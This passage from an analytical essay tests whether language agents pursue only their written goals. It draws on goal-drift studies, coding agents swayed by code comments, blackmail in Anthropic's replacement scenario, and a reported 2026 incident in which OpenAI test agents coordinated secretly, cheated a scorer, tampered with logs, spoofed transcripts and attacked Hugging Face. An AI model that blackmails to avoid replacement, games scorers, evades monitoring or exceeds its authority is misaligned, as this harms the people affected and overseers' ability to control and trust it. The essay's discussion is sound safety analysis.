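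Since then, developers have largely done what the critics expected. They train models by reinforcement learning to use tools and finish long tasks, and then tell them in the prompt that they are agents. The original reply therefore covers few current systems. Goldstein has since acknowledged part of the problem. In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), he and Peter Salib argue that language models have roughly human goals because they learned by imitating human text. But developers now train reasoning models in a second phase, which rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching answers that a program can check. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the training of AlphaZero and warn that human-like goals may drift as a result.

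Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggested safeguards that don't depend on the model's ignorance. Developers could keep using GPT-4 for reasoning and improve only the agent's memory and tools, or have GPT-4 rate how dangerous a stronger model's plans are. They could also let the agent act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan. But the copies would share the same weights, so a preference in those weights could bias all ten.

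### Confusing means with ends

The claim that language agents separate means from ends is testable, and Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, came close to testing it. Their agents managed a fictional company's share portfolio. Each agent's system prompt, the text that developers place before everything else the model reads, set its goal as either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available share served only one of the two goals.

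The researchers measured *goal drift* by comparing each agent with the same agent left undisturbed. If the undisturbed agent put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal and the tested agent put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They ran each test with 20 random seeds on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

In one experiment, an agent traded for 30 rounds while receiving news articles and emails from colleagues and investors that argued for a goal other than the one in its prompt, but never directly told it to switch. When the prompt only named profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the stronger models drifted most. Arguments worked better if they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, qualities that developers train into these models. But most of the drift disappeared when the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only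 goal" and that it should ignore emissions. A competing learned aim would probably have been harder to remove with a sentence. Much of the drift looks more like a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction, since a fund manager told only to make money might still listen to investors who care about the climate.

The other experiment resembles the one with the keys and chests. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but the prompt told it to make profits first, as a means to that end, until the fund reached a certain size. It was then supposed to sell its shares in polluting companies and invest in clean ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly. In 240 runs, it never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 rounds and filled more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). GPT-4o mini drifted badly from the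 goal after only 16 rounds. All the models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

The best model treated profit as a means, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini predicted, while a weaker one kept acting as if profit were the end. Arike and colleagues suspect that the weaker models were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When the researchers replaced those actions with meaningless text, drift still grew with the number of examples, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If this is right, GPT-4o mini drifted because its learned habit of continuing what it had been doing was stronger than the written goal, not because it had learned to desire profit.

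### Inheriting another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Over 30 rounds of pressure to abandon the profit goal, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero drift. These results support giving agents goals in plain words, at least when the words are clear and the agent's own record contains no earlier departures from the goal.

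The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds before another model took over with the same written goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, continued in GPT-4o mini's direction. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. Some of the others bought the right shares with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones. Recovery again depended partly on wording, as GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt said that the whole budget, including shares already held, had to serve the goal.

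After the models had spent 15 rounds maximizing profit, Menon and colleagues also edited the system prompt to call for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. A planner with a coded cost function wouldn't persist with the old goal, because it scores every plan with its current cost function and doesn't treat its past actions as examples to follow.

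A text can also contain more than one goal. In another test, the system prompt asked for profit and the user's first message asked for low emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always followed the user. Neither choice shows that a model has goals of its own, because both goals were written down and the agent had to pick one. But that choice depends on training, which differs between developers, rather than on the designers' code. How well a model obeyed the system prompt in this test also poorly predicted how well it resisted drift elsewhere.

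### Coding agents and unwelcome instructions

Habits and ambiguity explain most of these results. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, looked more directly for learned preferences. They gave coding agents 12 small programming tasks in a row, along with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one instruction was to export user records with names and personal details intact, which the company supposedly had legal permission to do. The opposite instruction was to anonymise all records.

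In half of the experiments, the existing code contained comments against the instruction, ranging from friendly tips to stern notices about legal compliance. The researchers ran every combination ten times on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. If an agent had no preferences, comments against privacy should have worked about as well as comments for it.

Without any comments, GPT-5 mini always obeyed the instruction to export full records. With comments in favor of privacy, it disobeyed almost every time. When it was instructed to protect privacy and the comments opposed this, it almost always obeyed. Haiku 4.5 also drifted toward privacy under pressure, while Grok drifted away from it, exporting personal details against its instructions when comments described them as useful. In another pair of experiments, the agents were instructed to save time by skipping a security check.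 By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was performing the check in every run, while Haiku 4.5 and Grok almost always skipped it.

Conflicting instructions could explain part of this, since an agent might treat a notice from the legal department as a newer order. The notices on one side may also have been more persuasive, because a warning about fines is a better reason to change course than a complaint about slow software. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they did little to establish causes and that their constraints were somewhat contrived. Still, the pattern across models is what one would expect if training had given them preferences that make them more likely to follow some written instructions than others.

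Most people would approve of a preference for privacy and security, and may be glad that an agent resists an order to be careless. But the agent's designers didn't write that preference, which is a problem for the argument about written objectives. Anyone able to add comments to the code could exploit the preference by inventing a security concern. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini dismissed evidence that misleading hints can bias a model's reasoning, arguing that nobody would give a language agent biased prompts. But a coding agent reads whatever the code contains, including such comments.

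### Threats of replacement in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers for harmful behaviour. In its best-known scenario, an agent handles email for a fictional company and has a written goal, such as promoting American industry. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and will soon replace it with a system that has a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

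These runs are weak evidence of a learned goal, because blackmail served the written goal. An agent told to promote American industry can't do so after someone has replaced it, and the instruction doesn't rule out any methods. A planner with a badly written objective might also choose blackmail.

The runs without a goal conflict are more informative because the agent's written goal gave it little reason to object to being replaced. In these runs, the agent learned from emails that its replacement would pursue the same goal. The models tested still resorted to blackmail some of the time, though nearly all did so less often than when the goals conflicted. With no conflict and no threat of replacement, almost none misbehaved. Training had apparently given the models some tendency to resist replacement for its own sake.

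That tendency may not be a settled aim. The models learned from human writing, in which characters who face destruction usually fight back, and the scenario paired a threat with a secret, as a thriller might. The researchers raised the possibility that the models were playing along with a story. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. One might expect the opposite if it had been playing along, although a model that suspects a test may also simply behave better. Whatever the explanation, the written goal can't account for the difference between the runs with a threat and those without.

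### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could solve cybersecurity problems and had reduced some safeguards to reveal their full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that around 700 took part in the attack.

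OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, through METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had concluded that their assigned problems were impossible and looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. The agents had not set out to harm Hugging Face. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings reports that they had a method of cheating on every problem within four hours, then spent days working together to get the cheats past the scorer and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked.

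A learned objective would explain this behavior well. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent when a scorer accepts its answer. If training problems were solvable and their scorers reliable, solving the problem and satisfying the scorer would have earned the same reward, just as doors and red things did in the maze. If a problem is impossible, an agent that had learned to solve problems would report failure, while one that had learned to satisfy the scorer would keep looking for another way to get its answer accepted.

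Misreading seems less likely, since an agent that sincerely believed its task was to satisfy the scorer would have little reason to tamper with logs. But role-play and conflicting instructions probably contributed. The board filled with requests and shared plans, and Shivam describes one agent that posted about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes another agent that reasoned "We should obey collective" shortly before agreeing to an experiment in which it would fail individually. Many agents may have joined in because the text in front of them showed other agents doing so, which is the same reason Qwen3-235B followed GPT-4o mini. At least one agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious.

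The investigators inferred the motive from what the agents did and wrote, and nobody has found an objective of this kind inside the models. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine such incidents in depth, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Until someone does this, the idea that training taught these agents to pursue the scorer's approval is a good explanation, but there is no direct proof of it.

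### How readable the plans were

The incident also tested the claim that a language agent can't keep its plans secret. The agents wrote their plans in text, and investigators could reconstruct a great deal from it. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had assumed that an agent could store notes only in the memory its designers gave it. Shivam reports that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages in shared software since training runs in May. OpenAI rebuilt that software in early July, but within days the agents found another way to use it.

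The investigators judged it "completely infeasible" to go through all the text by hand in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no specific lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught one. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts they examined had been spoofed. A stored sentence is far easier to interpret than a network's weights, but this helps only if people find the sentence, have time to read it and can trust that it is genuine.

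### Limits on an agent's authority

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is weaker evidence about learned goals than the Hugging Face incident, because a model might exceed its authority by pursuing a goal nobody wrote, by misjudging where the limit is, or by giving the task too much weight relative to the restriction.

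If one of LeCun's guardrails fails because its penalty is too low, people can look up the penalty and raise it. A limit written as a sentence in a prompt has no explicit weight that developers can look up or change. They can rewrite the sentence or train the model further, but they have to run the agent to find out whether either has worked.

Developers can also enforce a limit in the surrounding program, like the hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. Such a limit doesn't depend on how the model interprets it. In July, OpenAI relied on one to keep its agents apart, but the agents found a gap in it.
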